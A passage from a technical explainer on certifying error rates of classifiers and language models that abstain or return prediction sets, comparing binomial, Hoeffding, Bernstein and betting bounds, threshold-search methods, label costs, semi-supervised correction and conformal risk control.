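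With the exact binomial bound, the assistant answered every request, so the classifier's error rate on all requests must have been well below the 10% limit. The refusals under the other bounds were therefore due to the bounds and not to the classifier. Basu calls the betting bound the tightest that uses no data from another source, but the assistant answered only 96.0% of requests with it, compared with 100% with the exact bound.

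A second collection, NyayaBench v2, had 20 types of request and only 134 calibration examples. At the 10% limit, the exact and betting bounds both allowed the assistant to answer 18.5% of requests, compared with 3.4% for the Hoeffding bound without the division. If the assistant answers 18.5% of requests, limiting errors to 10% of all requests would allow up to 54% of the stored responses it gives to be wrong.

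### Testing only the answered inputs

To limit the selective risk, the developer tests only the calibration examples that the classifier answers. At λ = 0.7, the classifier answers for 600 photographs and gets 44 wrong. If the selective risk were 10%, the chance of 44 or fewer errors among 600 answers would be about 1.5%. A developer testing only this threshold, with δ at 10%, could accept it with up to 50 errors.

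The number of answers is random, since another calibration set might contain 580 or 620 photographs that score above 0.7. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, give a short proof that the test is still valid. At a fixed threshold, every photograph is either declined, answered correctly or answered wrongly. Given that exactly 600 photographs were answered, those 600 are independent draws from the population of photographs that the classifier would answer. Each is wrong with probability equal to the selective risk, so the number of errors is binomial with 600 trials. The same argument works for any number of answers, so the test's failure probability is at most δ for each possible number and therefore also on average over them.

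Dong and Shinnou state the result for exchangeable data, but their proof relies on the stronger assumption of independence. They also prove that the guarantee holds when a developer searches a grid of thresholds with a Bonferroni correction. Their printed algorithm omits the correction, so a developer who copies it does not get that guarantee.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the developer can apply any bound for such losses to the answered examples, using the number of answers as n. Fewer answers mean a wider margin, even if the calibration set is large.

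### From the 2017 algorithm to Learn then Test

Geifman and El-Yaniv already used this binomial test in 2017. Their algorithm sorts the calibration examples by score and looks for the lowest safe cut-off by binary search. It starts in the middle of the list and computes the exact binomial bound on the errors among the answered examples. If the bound is below the limit, it tries a lower cut-off next; otherwise it tries a higher one. With 5,000 examples the search takes 13 steps, so each step gets a failure probability of δ/13.

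A test on CIFAR-10 used a network that classified 93.5% of the images correctly, with about 5,000 images for calibration, 5,000 for testing, and δ set to 0.1%. With a 1% error limit, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. It answered 84.7% with a 2% limit and 96.0% with a 5% limit. The test error was below the limit in each case.

The published proof sketch has a gap. It treats each cut-off as fixed, but the search chooses later cut-offs using the errors at earlier ones. For example, the second step tests one of two cut-offs, depending on the first result, so either of two bounds could fail, but the division of δ accounts for only one. In practice the algorithm seems more conservative than necessary. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, drew 10,000 calibration sets for each of twelve combinations of model, language and limit, and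 found that the algorithm exceeded the limit in at most 0.4% of draws, although δ allowed 5%.

LTT gives a cleaner guarantee because the developer lists the candidate thresholds in advance and corrects for all of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to an ImageNet classifier with α set to 15% and δ to 10%, using 5,000 calibration images and 45,000 test images. They listed 1,001 thresholds from 0 to 1 and repeated the experiment over 100 random splits. With this much data, a test of a single threshold can accept a measured error rate only slightly below α. If the network answers 4,000 of the calibration images, the test at the full δ accepts up to 570 errors, or 14.25%.

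The analysis excluded thresholds at which the network gave answers for fewer than 25 calibration images. With 14 or fewer answers, a 15% error rate cannot be ruled out at δ = 10% even if all of them are correct, so testing such a threshold is pointless.

### The minimum refusal rate

If the classifier is wrong more often than the limit allows, it has to decline some inputs, however good the bound is. Kotte gives a simple formula for the minimum it must decline.

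Let μ be the error rate when the system answers everything, and let p be the answer rate. Every potential error is on either an answered input or a declined one. If the selective risk is at most α, wrong answers make up at most αp of all inputs. The declined inputs make up 1−p of all inputs, and at most all of them would have been errors. This gives

μ ≤ αp + (1−p).

Solving for the refusal rate gives

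1−p ≥ (μ−α) / (1−α).

In the running example μ is 20% and α is 10%, so the system must decline at least 11.1% of photographs. Out of 1,000 photographs, it would get 200 wrong. Declining 100 of those is not enough, because the other 100 errors would be among only 900 answers, an error rate of 11.1%. The system has to decline 112 of them, which leaves 88 errors among 888 answers.

The system reaches this minimum only if it would have misclassified every photograph it declines. In the table, the system meets the limit at λ = 0.7 but declines 40% of photographs, because it would have classified many of those correctly. If the scores are random, the error rate among answers stays at 20% however many photographs the system declines.

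Kotte also gives a version for losses that never exceed some maximum M below 1, which replaces 1−α with M−α. The required refusal rate is then higher, because declining an input removes at most M of loss.

A developer can estimate the average loss, μ, on a few hundred labelled examples before choosing any bound. In Kotte's examples, which use language models to find names in news text, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 24% and had to decline at least 15.6% of inputs to meet a 10% limit. A model with 3 billion parameters had an average loss of 42% and had to decline at least 35.6%. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, five smaller models had an average error rate of 80%, so they would have to decline at least 78%.

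### Certifying language models

In a June 2026 study, Kotte tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on eight datasets. The study covers 179 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score, each at four risk limits up to 20%, for a total of 716 configurations. Kotte calls the method "conformal risk control", but the guarantee is a high-probability bound on the selective risk, with δ set to 10%.

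As noted in the third section, the Hoeffding bound certified 51 of the 716 configurations, the empirical Bernstein bound 72 and the betting bound 80, or 11%. Almost all the successes were in tasks where the losses varied little, such as filling in structured records, where the average loss was 3.3%. The betting bound certified 72 of the 88 low-variance configurations but only 8 of the other 628. In the 51 configurations that all three bounds certified, the average refusal rate was 7.6% with Hoeffding, 6.9% with empirical Bernstein and 6.2% with betting.

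The minimum refusal rate explains part of this. Most models had error rates far above the limit on question answering, classification and name finding. Weak scores also contributed. For name finding in news text, the gap between the model's top two token probabilities ranked a better output above a worse one only about 54% of the time, when chance is 50%. Asking the model the same question ten times and measuring how often its answers agreed raised this to 71%.

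Looser limits helped on the harder tasks and changed which bound was best. At a 40% limit, the Hoeffding bound certified 57 of the 179 combinations, the betting bound 55, and the Bernstein bound 48.

In the main run, no certified configuration exceeded its limit on the test data. Over five random splits, one of the 409 configurations certified by betting exceeded its limit. This is far below the 10% that δ allows, which suggests that the bounds were conservative or that most of the certified models were well under the limit.

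When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another, however, for example from news text to social media posts, the error rate among answers exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers. Answering every input in the new datasets would have produced error rates between 40% and 84%, so meeting the limit would have required refusing at least 33% to 82% of inputs. A threshold chosen on easier data would not necessarily refuse that many. A method that adjusted the threshold after each answer also failed in 14 of the 16 transfers. A monitor that received the correct answer for every input, including the declined ones, did not exceed the limit in any transfer.

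### Should one failed test end the search?

The selective risk, which is the error rate on the questions the system answers, can rise or fall as the threshold increases, so the developer needs a statistically valid way to search over thresholds. Papers from late 2026 differ on whether to use fixed-sequence testing or a grid with a Bonferroni correction.

In the table at the start of this section, a developer who uses fixed-sequence testing from λ = 0.9 downwards fails at the first threshold and certifies nothing. The p-value at 0.9 is 45% because nine of the 100 most confident answers are wrong. With a Bonferroni correction, each of the five thresholds is tested at 2%. Both 0.8 and 0.7 pass, so the developer can deploy 0.7.

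#### The case for a grid

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) make this argument in *Unanimously Wrong* for a system that answers medical exam questions. The system samples eight answers from a language model and, if they disagree, retrieves documents and tries again. On the MedQA benchmark, all eight answers agreed in the first round for 746 questions (59%), and 100 of these unanimous answers were wrong. Agreement is the same for all 746, so it cannot separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

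The researchers therefore used two other signals: whether the eight explanations supported each other, and how many of the eight answers stayed the same when the system retrieved evidence against them and asked again. Across three benchmarks, the majority answer changed in 14% to 27% of the wrong cases and 3% to 6% of the correct ones. This second signal is useful but weak, because most wrong answers did not change.

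They tested 20 answer rates, from 5% to 100% in steps of 5 points, separately for unanimous questions and for those where agreement came later. Dividing a δ of 5% among these 40 tests meant each had to pass at the 0.125% level. At a 15% error limit, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions on average and got 9.0% of those wrong. Its error rate stayed within the limit on all 50 random splits.

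However, the error rate on all unanimous questions was 13.4%, so answering them all would have met the 15% limit. The system declined 45% because about 373 calibration questions were too few to prove that the error rate was below the limit at such a strict confidence level. A threshold that answers all 373 passes only if it makes at most 35 errors, and we would expect about 50. With 875 calibration questions, the system answered 89%.

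The larger calibration set also produced a certificate at a 10% limit, under which the system answered 22% of unanimous questions. This result is more informative because the system would have exceeded that limit if it had answered every question. The result also contradicts the paper's remark that a group of questions with an error rate above the limit gets no certified threshold.

The grid consists of answer rates, so the score cut-offs depend on the calibration data, and the usual proof needed one addition. Wang and colleagues show that the binomial test remains valid if the developer counts only the questions that score strictly above the cut-off. Given the cut-off, those questions are still independent draws from the population that the system would answer. The question that sets the cut-off is not such a draw, so the developer must leave it out.

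They prefer the grid because one wrong answer among the highest-scoring questions can end a fixed sequence before it certifies anything. At the grid's first point, the system would answer about 19 of the 373 calibration questions. With an error limit of 15% and δ at 5%, 19 correct answers are just enough to pass, and a single mistake ends the search.

They say the correction changes the level of each test by only a constant factor. In the running example, correcting for a grid of 20 thresholds lowers the number of acceptable errors among 600 answers from 50 to 41. This reduction is moderate, but it is unnecessary if the system's most confident answers are reliable.

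#### Starting the sequence later

Another response is to keep fixed-sequence testing but skip the thresholds with too few answers. *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) does this for a language model that can answer directly or reason at length first. The model answers directly only when its score is above a certified threshold. Testing starts at the first threshold with enough answers to pass if none are wrong. At δ = 5%, that takes 59 answers for a 5% error limit and 299 for a 1% limit. Variants of the same question count as one answer because their errors are not independent.

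At the 5% limit, a model with 27 billion parameters answered 24.5% of 8,359 test questions directly, with an error rate of 3.9%. No threshold was certified at 5% for a related model with 9 billion parameters, although one was for a smaller model with 4 billion. Ding and colleagues explain that the sequence stops immediately if the most confident answers contain errors. One of the ten thresholds certified across four models and four limits had an error rate of 10.5% on the test data, above its limit of 10%.

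Starting at the minimum number of answers makes it possible to pass the first test, but only with no errors. With α and δ at 10%, the minimum is 22 answers. If the true error rate among the most confident answers is 2%, the chance that all 22 are correct is only 64%, so the developer certifies nothing in 36% of calibration sets. If the sequence instead starts at a threshold with about 100 answers, the first test allows up to five errors, and a system with a 2% error rate passes more than 98% of the time. The developer can then no longer certify a threshold with fewer than 100 answers, but such a threshold would rarely be worth deploying.

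The starting point may also have affected Kotte's results. Kotte began each search at the first threshold with at least 20 answers and stopped at the first failure. At a 10% limit, an error-free record needs 150 answers to pass Kotte's version of the Hoeffding bound, 71 for Bernstein and at least 49 for betting. Unless the first threshold tested already has that many answers, the search fails there even if every answer is correct. The counts of 51, 72 and 80 may therefore reflect this rule as much as the bounds, and starting at a threshold with more answers could have certified more.

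To be sure the guarantee holds, the developer should choose the starting threshold from training data or a separate set of scores. Ding and colleagues argue that counting answers in the calibration set is harmless because it does not use the labels, but the proof of fixed-sequence testing assumes that the order of the tests does not depend on any of the calibration data.

#### What the measurements show

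Brom and Weigang compared fixed-sequence testing with the 2017 algorithm, which also corrects for its search but does not stop at the first failure. They used models that assign a probability to each option in a list supplied by the user. They treated 2,000 MASSIVE requests as the whole population, drew calibration sets of 1,000 from them, and set δ to 5%.

With fixed-sequence testing, models answered at least as many requests as with the 2017 algorithm in 11 of 12 cases. At a 1% error limit, one model answered an average of 338 of every 1,000 requests with fixed-sequence testing, compared with 156 with the 2017 algorithm. The exception was a weaker model at a 5% limit, which answered 471 with fixed-sequence testing and 694 with the 2017 algorithm. Wang and colleagues warn about this kind of case, in which early failures keep the test from reaching good thresholds later in the sequence.

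Brom and Weigang also tried a rule that checks every threshold without correction and keeps the lowest one that passes a Bayesian version of the binomial bound. It answered 750 requests per 1,000 in the exceptional case, and it exceeded the limit in at most 3.7% of draws in each of the 12 cases. The rule has no general guarantee, but they prove that if it uses the same bound as fixed-sequence testing, its failure probability is at most δ plus the probability that the two searches choose different thresholds. A developer can check whether the thresholds differ on one calibration set, but can only estimate how often they would differ on others.

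If errors become steadily rarer as the score rises, fixed-sequence testing that starts from a threshold with about 100 answers will usually allow more answers than a corrected grid. If the system makes confident mistakes, as the medical system did, a coarse grid or a sequence with several starting points is safer. The developer has to choose the method, like the bound, before looking at the calibration labels.

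## What does the guarantee cost in set size and labelled data?

With a safety margin, a system that gives single answers declines more inputs, and one that returns prediction sets returns larger sets. Set size is the number of classes in the set or, for numerical predictions, the length of the interval, which is how Park and colleagues measure it. More labelled data reduces the margin, so the developer can choose between labelling more data and accepting larger sets or more declined inputs.

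### From margin to set size

With the exact binomial bound, the developer in the running example accepts at most 87 misses among 1,000 photographs, so the measured error has to be 1.3 percentage points below the 10% limit. A developer who knew the true risk curve could deploy the threshold where the error rate is exactly 10%. The guarantee costs the difference in average set size between those two thresholds, which is roughly

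extra size ≈ margin × slope,

where the slope is the number of classes that the average set gains when the error rate falls by one percentage point.

For the image classifier, the slope depends on the fraction of added classes that are true. Each photograph has one true class, so when the developer raises λ, the error rate falls by the average number of true classes added per photograph. If one in 20 added classes is true, the sets gain 20 classes for each miss avoided, so lowering the error rate by one percentage point adds 0.2 classes to the average set. If one in 1,000 is true, the same reduction adds 10.

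Set size usually grows faster as the error rate gets lower. The remaining misses are photographs whose true class has a very low score. Because the same threshold applies to every photograph, lowering it enough to include those classes also adds many wrong classes to the sets for other photographs.

The following curve is invented to show the effect.

| Error rate | 10% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
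| Average classes per set | 2.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 18 | 50 |

The curve is nearly flat between 10% and 5%, where a one-point margin adds 0.2 classes to the average set, and steep between 3% and 2%, where it adds 10. With a 10% limit, the exact bound's margin of 1.3 points raises the average set from 2.5 classes to about 2.8. With a 3% limit, the exact bound allows 22 misses in 1,000, a margin of only 0.8 points, but this doubles the average set from 8 classes to 16. The simple Hoeffding margin is 3.4 points at any limit. It adds about 0.7 classes at the 10% limit, but at the 3% limit no measured error is low enough, so the system has to return all 1,000 classes.

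A steep curve also makes the average set size depend more on which calibration set happens to be drawn. At the 3% limit, four calibration sets in five would give an average between about 9 and 27 classes, with the same network and procedure.

*Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) reports average set sizes for several language models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Every model's sets shrank as the error limit rose, but the Qwen2.5 models' sets shrank more gradually and were still larger than the other models' at a limit of 50%.

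### Large sets that more labels cannot shrink

More labels reduce only the margin. In the invented curve, a developer with a 10% limit would need 2.8 classes per photograph with 1,000 labels and 2.5 with unlimited labels. That 2.5 reflects how well the network ranks the true class, and only a better network or a better score can reduce it.

A developer can estimate how much the margin adds to the average set size by comparing the size at the deployed threshold with the size at the threshold where the measured error equals the limit. Unlabelled photographs from the same source are enough to measure both sizes, because counting the classes in a set requires no labels. If the two sizes are close, more labels are not worth paying for.

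The choice of loss can matter more than the margin or the network. Suppose one photograph in ten has five objects and a set that omits one of them, while the other photographs have complete sets. The risk is 2% if the loss is the share of objects omitted, but 10% if the loss is 1 whenever anything is missing. A 10% limit is therefore much harder to meet with the second loss and requires larger sets.

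Bates and colleagues compared these two losses on MS-COCO, using 4,000 photographs for calibration and 1,000 for testing. Their own sets had to contain at least 90% of the correct labels on average. The conformal baseline used the same family of sets, but its sets had to contain every correct label for 90% of photographs. This all-or-nothing loss is at least as large as the other on every photograph, so it requires a larger threshold at the same limit. Bates and colleagues plot the set sizes but give no averages, and describe their own sets only as reasonable in size.

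Their ImageNet experiment used an easier loss. They gave each of the 1,000 classes a random penalty between 0 and 1 for omitting it, and limited the average penalty to 10%. Since the penalties average about 0.5, the sets can omit the true class for roughly one photograph in five if the misses are unrelated to the penalties. They used 30,000 photographs for calibration, which reduces even the simple Hoeffding margin to 0.6 points. Over 100 random splits, the three methods in their plot gave sets of overlapping sizes, as expected with margins this small.

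### Greedy sets

Some nested families give smaller sets than others at the same risk. Bates and colleagues propose a greedy construction, which adds the most dangerous omissions first. If leaving out class y costs a fixed loss L_y, the set for an input contains every class for which

L_y × (probability of class y)

is at or above a cut-off. In the brain-scan example, suppose that "normal" has a probability of 95% and a loss of 0.1, while "stroke" has a probability of 1% and a loss of 100. The products are 0.095 and 1, so "stroke" enters the set first, although it is far less likely.

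Bates and colleagues prove that no other sets with the same or lower risk have a smaller average size. Removing any class from the greedy sets would raise the risk by at least the cut-off, while adding any other class would lower it by less than the cut-off. Removing some classes without raising the risk therefore requires adding at least as many others.

The theorem assumes that the developer knows the exact probability of every class for every input, and that the loss for omitting a class doesn't depend on what else is in the set. A second theorem covers losses that add up a penalty for each omitted label, and ranks labels by their expected penalty. For other losses, the greedy algorithm recalculates the danger of omitting each remaining label after every addition, but there is no proof that the resulting set is the smallest possible.

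In practice, the developer has only the network's estimated probabilities. Poor estimates make the sets larger than necessary but do not affect the guarantee. Bates and colleagues describe their ImageNet experiment as ranking classes by probability alone, ignoring the penalties. The greedy rule for that loss would probably have given smaller sets.

### How many labelled examples are enough?

In one experiment, Bates and colleagues predicted which pixels in medical images belonged to polyps, which are growths in the bowel. They used 1,000 of their 1,781 images for calibration. The loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the predicted set left out, averaged over the polyps in the image, so missing a small polyp entirely added as much to the loss as missing a large one. With a limit of 10%, the average set was about as large as the average polyp, so 1,000 labelled images were enough to produce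 useful sets.

The second experiment was on protein structure. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, outputs probabilities for the distances between a protein's building blocks, and Bates and colleagues turned these into sets of possible distances. They wanted the true distances to be within 2 ångströms of the sets on average, but had only 35 proteins for calibration and 36 for testing. They call the finite-sample bounds "hopelessly conservative" at this size. The distances ranged from 2 to 20 ångströms, so the loss could be as high as 18, and the simple Hoeffding margin would be about 3.3 ångströms, which exceeds the limit even if the measured loss is zero. The sharper Hoeffding formula could certify the limit only if the measured loss were below about 0.3.

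They used the normal approximation instead and report that it nearly controlled the risk, which they find encouraging for small calibration sets. But they had no measured distances, so they drew the "true" ones at random from AlphaFold's predicted probabilities. This made those probabilities correct by construction, and so made the test easier than a real one.

Bates and colleagues generally recommend 1,000 to 10,000 calibration examples. Their rule of thumb is that the upper bound should be within 10% of the true risk, so a true risk of 10% should give a bound of at most 11%. They conclude from their simulations that about 1,000 examples are enough for a risk limit of 10%, a few thousand for 1%, and about 10,000 for 0.1%.

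This guidance is too optimistic for 0-or-1 losses. By the same rule of thumb, the exact binomial bound needs a calibration set with 170 to 190 misses. That takes about 1,700 examples at an error rate of 10%, 19,000 at 1% and 190,000 at 0.1%. With 10,000 examples and a limit of 0.1%, the exact bound allows at most 5 misses, so the measured error can be at most half the limit. The recommended numbers are more realistic for losses that vary little, such as some in the simulations.

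In a test described in *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction* (2026), certifying a squared error of at most 0.1 took at least 282 calibration examples, even for a predictor with no error on any of them.

### A stricter δ is cheap and a stricter α is expensive

The table shows how many misses the exact binomial bound allows among 1,000 photographs. The last column gives the highest allowed measured error as a share of the limit.

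| Risk limit α | Failure probability δ | Misses accepted | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 87 | 87% |
| 10% | 1% | 78 | 78% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 71 | 71% |
| 5% | 10% | 40 | 80% |
| 1% | 10% | 5 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10% | not even 0 | – |

Making the failure probability 100 times smaller lowers the acceptable number of misses from 87 to 71. On the invented curve, that adds about 0.3 classes to the average set. The increase is small because the chance of a misleading calibration set falls very quickly as the margin widens.

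Lowering the risk limit from 10% to 1% makes the sets larger and the margin a bigger share of the limit. In the invented example, the sets contain 50 classes instead of 2.5, even with unlimited labels. The margin takes up half of the new limit, because 1,000 photographs contain only about ten misses at an error rate of 1%, too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The developer needs roughly ten times as many labels to bring the margin back to about the same share of the limit as before.

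Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, give an approximation that separates the two effects. To certify a setting with true risk R by betting, the average number of labels needed is about

2 ln(1/δ) × (1 + V/(α−R)²),

where V is the variance of the loss. The formula is meant for small δ, but it gives a rough idea in the running example too. With α and δ at 10%, certifying a threshold whose true error rate is 8% takes about 850 labels, and each further tenfold cut in δ adds another 850. If the true error rate is 9%, the gap to the limit is half as wide and the number rises to about 3,800. Small sets require a threshold whose risk is close to the limit, and those thresholds are the most expensive to certify.

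### Adding unlabelled data

Unlabelled photographs are often plentiful, and a model can guess their labels. A developer who adds these photographs to the calibration set and treats the guesses as true labels loses the guarantee, because wrong guesses can make the error rate look lower than it is. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the guesses but corrects for their mistakes with a small labelled set. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) adapts this method to risk-controlling prediction sets.

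Let Lᵢ be the real loss on a labelled photograph, and L̃ᵢ the loss computed with the guessed label instead. The developer estimates the risk at each threshold as

(average of L̃ on N unlabelled photographs) + (average of L − L̃ on n labelled photographs).

The first term is precise because N is large, but it may be biased. The second term estimates that bias. The expected value of the sum is the true risk, however bad the guesses are.

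The variance of this estimate is Var(L̃)/N + Var(L−L̃)/n, compared with Var(L)/n for the labelled photographs alone. If N is large and the guesses usually give the right loss, the first term is close to zero and the second is small. If the guesses are poor, L−L̃ can vary as much as L or more, in which case the developer gains nothing.

#### Two ways to bound the estimate

The developer still needs an upper confidence bound. Einbinder and colleagues give a general one, which divides the unlabelled data into n blocks and pairs each block with one labelled example. Each pair gives one number. These n numbers are independent and each has the true risk as its expected value, so the betting bound applies. However, with a 0-or-1 loss the numbers can range from −1 to 2, and this wider range makes the bound looser when n is small.

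Their version for 0-or-1 losses computes one exact binomial bound for the guessed error rate and another for the corrections, splits δ between them, and adds the two bounds. It counts a correction only when the guessed label hides a real miss, so every correction is 0 or 1. Ignoring corrections in the other direction can only raise the estimate, so the bound remains valid.

Suppose there are 1,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled photographs, and the measured error rate is 10%. The labelled photographs alone give an upper bound of 11.3%. If the guesses reveal nine in ten misses and raise no false alarms, the guessed error rate is 9%, and the guesses need correcting on ten of the labelled photographs. Allowing a 1% chance of failure for the bound on the guessed error rate and 9% for the bound on the correction gives a total of 10.9%, about what 2,200 labelled photographs would give alone. The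 total is 11.1% if the guesses reveal seven in ten misses, and 11.4% if they reveal none, which is slightly worse than ignoring the unlabelled data.

#### Results with few and many labels

Einbinder and colleagues tested the general version and the version for 0-or-1 losses on ImageNet, with α set to 15% and δ to 10%. The guessed labels came from a network that is right about 81% of the time. With 130 labelled photographs, the exact bound on labelled data alone allows only 13 misses, or 10%, well below the 15% target. The version for 0-or-1 losses was less conservative than the exact bound and did better than the general version. As the number of labels grew, the general version overtook both the exact bound and the 0-or-1 version.

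They also replaced some of the wrong guesses with true labels while keeping the labelled set at 130. The sets became smaller and the error rate varied less between splits, which supports the claim that the gain comes from accurate guesses. A version based on the normal approximation gave even smaller sets, but with 130 labels it exceeded the risk limit in 18% of splits instead of the permitted 10%. Treating the guesses as real labels failed, as expected, because the network's top class enters the set no later than the true class does, so the guessed loss can never exceed the real one.

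In a second experiment, a language model classified film reviews and could stop reading early once it was confident. The researchers limited the resulting loss of accuracy to 10%, with δ at 1%, and used 50,000 unlabelled reviews. With 300 labelled reviews, the general version never let the model stop early, while the version for 0-or-1 losses, which uses exact bounds, let it stop earlier than labelled data alone did at most points in the text. With 4,000 labelled reviews, the general version let the model stop earlier than labelled data alone did, but the 0-or-1 version no longer did. A developer with a few hundred labels and a 0-or-1 loss should therefore use the version with exact bounds, and one with several thousand labels should use the general version.

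Both versions assume that the labelled, unlabelled and future examples all come from the same source. For a hospital's scanner, unlabelled photographs scraped from the internet would violate this assumption. The model that predicts the labels must also be fixed in advance. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) points out that a developer without a good pre-trained model has to use some of the labels to train one, which leaves fewer for the correction.

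### Relying on an automatic judge only when it helps

For language models, the guessed labels often come from an automatic judge, another language model that grades the answers. The developer usually doesn't know in advance whether the judge is good enough to reduce the need for human labels. Park, Zecchin and Simeone's method, R-AutoEval+, learns this from the labelled data as it runs.

The method multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. For each human-labelled example, it computes

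real loss + ρ × (judge's average loss on a block of unlabelled examples − judge's loss on this example).

At ρ = 0 this is the ordinary loss, and at ρ = 1 it is the general version of Einbinder and colleagues' method. Its expected value is the true risk for every ρ. The betting game then runs with ten values of ρ at once. In effect, ten bettors each start with a tenth of the money, and the developer certifies the setting once their combined wealth reaches 1/δ. A bettor with a useful ρ soon holds most of the money.

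In a simulation with a true error rate of 10% and a limit of 12%, most of the money moved to ρ near 0.9 when the judge was right 99% of the time, to about 0.5 when it was right 90% of the time, and to 0 when it was right 70% of the time.

Park, Zecchin and Simeone prove that, for small enough δ, the method needs no more human labels on average than either ignoring the judge or relying on it fully. The restriction to small δ matters because, at worst, only one bettor makes money, and it must multiply its share by 10/δ instead of 1/δ. With δ at 10%, that is a hundredfold gain instead of a tenfold one. The extra factor of ten becomes negligible only when 1/δ is very large.

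Nevertheless, the method worked well at δ = 10% in their experiments. In the first, they looked for the smallest compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, that lost at most 10% in performance on trivia questions. They used between 100 and 300 human-labelled examples and a judge with 70 billion parameters. With the judge at full or moderately reduced numerical precision, R-AutoEval+ found smaller acceptable models than either alternative. When they reduced the judge's precision further, R-AutoEval+ matched the results from human labels alone. Relying fully on a judge could result in selecting a larger model than using no judge.

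In the second experiment, Farzaneh and Simeone chose the shortest acceptable prompt from 25 candidates, using 200 human-labelled examples and a Bonferroni correction. R-AutoEval+ found shorter prompts than both alternatives, whatever the judge's quality. They set the error limit to the lowest value at which the method that relies fully on the judge could certify a prompt, so the experiment compares the methods at one favourable limit per task. They present R-AutoEval+ as a way to run Learn then Test when human labels are scarce.

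*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) argues that each additional judge can add information, but that combining and checking the judges uses up labels.

A developer could instead use a judge's verdicts directly as labels. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calibrates a judge on human labels so that its error rate on the cases it decides stays below a limit with high probability. When the judge is uncertain, the system searches the web for evidence, and if that doesn't help, it passes the case to a person. This saves human work on later cases, but some of the verdicts may still be wrong. If up to 5% are wrong, the measured error rate could be five percentage points too low. To guarantee a 10% limit with these labels, the developer would need to keep the measured error plus the confidence margin below 5%.

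## How does a high-probability guarantee compare with one that holds on average?

In the running example, with a 10% limit, the exact binomial bound allows at most 87 misses among 1,000 photographs, while conformal risk control (CRC) allows up to 99. CRC's guarantee is weaker because it limits the expected loss only on average over calibration sets.

### One imaginary example with the worst possible loss

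Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from the same ingredients as for a risk-controlling prediction set: nested sets and a loss that never rises as the sets grow. Let B be the largest possible loss, which is 1 for the image classifier. The developer adds one imaginary example with loss B to the calibration set and takes the smallest λ at which the average over all n+1 examples is at most α:

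λ̂ = inf {λ : (n/(n+1)) R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α}.

If no λ passes, the developer deploys the largest one. With 1,000 photographs, the number of misses plus one, divided by 1,001, must be at most 10%, which allows 99 misses. In the sorted list of thresholds from the second section, CRC takes the 901st value, one place above the naive rule's choice, and the exact binomial rule takes the 913th.

For a 0-or-1 loss, CRC gives the same prediction sets as *split conformal prediction*, the usual form of conformal prediction, which uses a separate calibration set. CRC extends that method to other monotone losses, such as the share of objects that a set omits. The guarantee is

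E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α,

where Lₙ₊₁ is the loss on a new example and the expectation is over both the calibration set and the new example.

To prove this, suppose the developer could also see the new photograph's correct label. They could then average the n+1 real losses and choose λ′, the smallest threshold at which this average is at most α. The new photograph's real loss is never more than B, so any threshold that keeps the average at or below α with the imaginary loss of B also does so with the real loss. λ′ is therefore at most λ̂. The loss never rises as λ increases, so the new photograph's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ′.

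The value of λ′ depends on the group of n+1 photographs, not on their order. If the photographs are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any member of the group, so its expected loss at λ′ is the average of the n+1 losses at λ′. That average is at most α by the choice of λ′.

The theorem also requires every example's loss to be at most α at the largest λ. It does not require independent examples, and its proof uses no concentration inequality.

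CRC's guarantee is also nearly tight. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1) if the examples are i.i.d., the losses are non-negative and the loss has zero probability of jumping at any fixed λ. One B/(n+1) comes from assuming that the new example has the maximum loss, B, and the other comes from the drop in the average when a single example's loss falls. In the running example, the expected error rate is therefore between 9.8% and 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also construct a case showing that the factor of 2 is necessary in general, although a factor of 1 is enough for a 0-or-1 loss.

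### Why the correction shrinks so fast

CRC's condition is the same as requiring the empirical risk to be at most α − (B−α)/n. With 1,000 photographs, the margin (B−α)/n is 0.09 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for the exact binomial bound.

| Calibration examples | Misses CRC accepts | Misses exact binomial accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 87 |
| 10,000 | 999 | 961 |

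A confidence bound has to allow for random fluctuations in the empirical risk, which shrink in proportion to 1/√n. CRC doesn't, because its guarantee is an average over calibration sets, and the errors from thresholds that are too small nearly cancel those from thresholds that are too large. It corrects only for the one example whose loss is unknown, which has a weight of 1/(n+1) in the average loss over all n+1 examples. With ten times as many examples, CRC's margin is ten times smaller, while a confidence bound's margin is only about three times smaller.

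### The true error rate of one deployed threshold

A developer who calibrates once gets one threshold, whose error rate may be far from the average. For a 0-or-1 loss without ties, the distribution of that error rate is known exactly for any classifier.

Each calibration photograph has a smallest λ at which its set contains the true class. The true error rates at these 1,000 thresholds behave like independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A rule that accepts k misses uses the threshold with the (k+1)-th smallest error rate. That error rate follows the Beta distribution with parameters k+1 and n−k, which has mean (k+1)/(n+1).

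The (k+1)-th smallest value is above 10% exactly when at most k values are at or below 10%. The chance of deploying a threshold with a true error rate above 10% is therefore the binomial probability of at most k misses in n trials with a 10% error rate. Vovk gives this result in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Hulsman extends it to data with ties, since ties can only lower the true error rate.

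| Rule | Misses accepted | Average true error rate | Chance it is above 10% | Chance it is above 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
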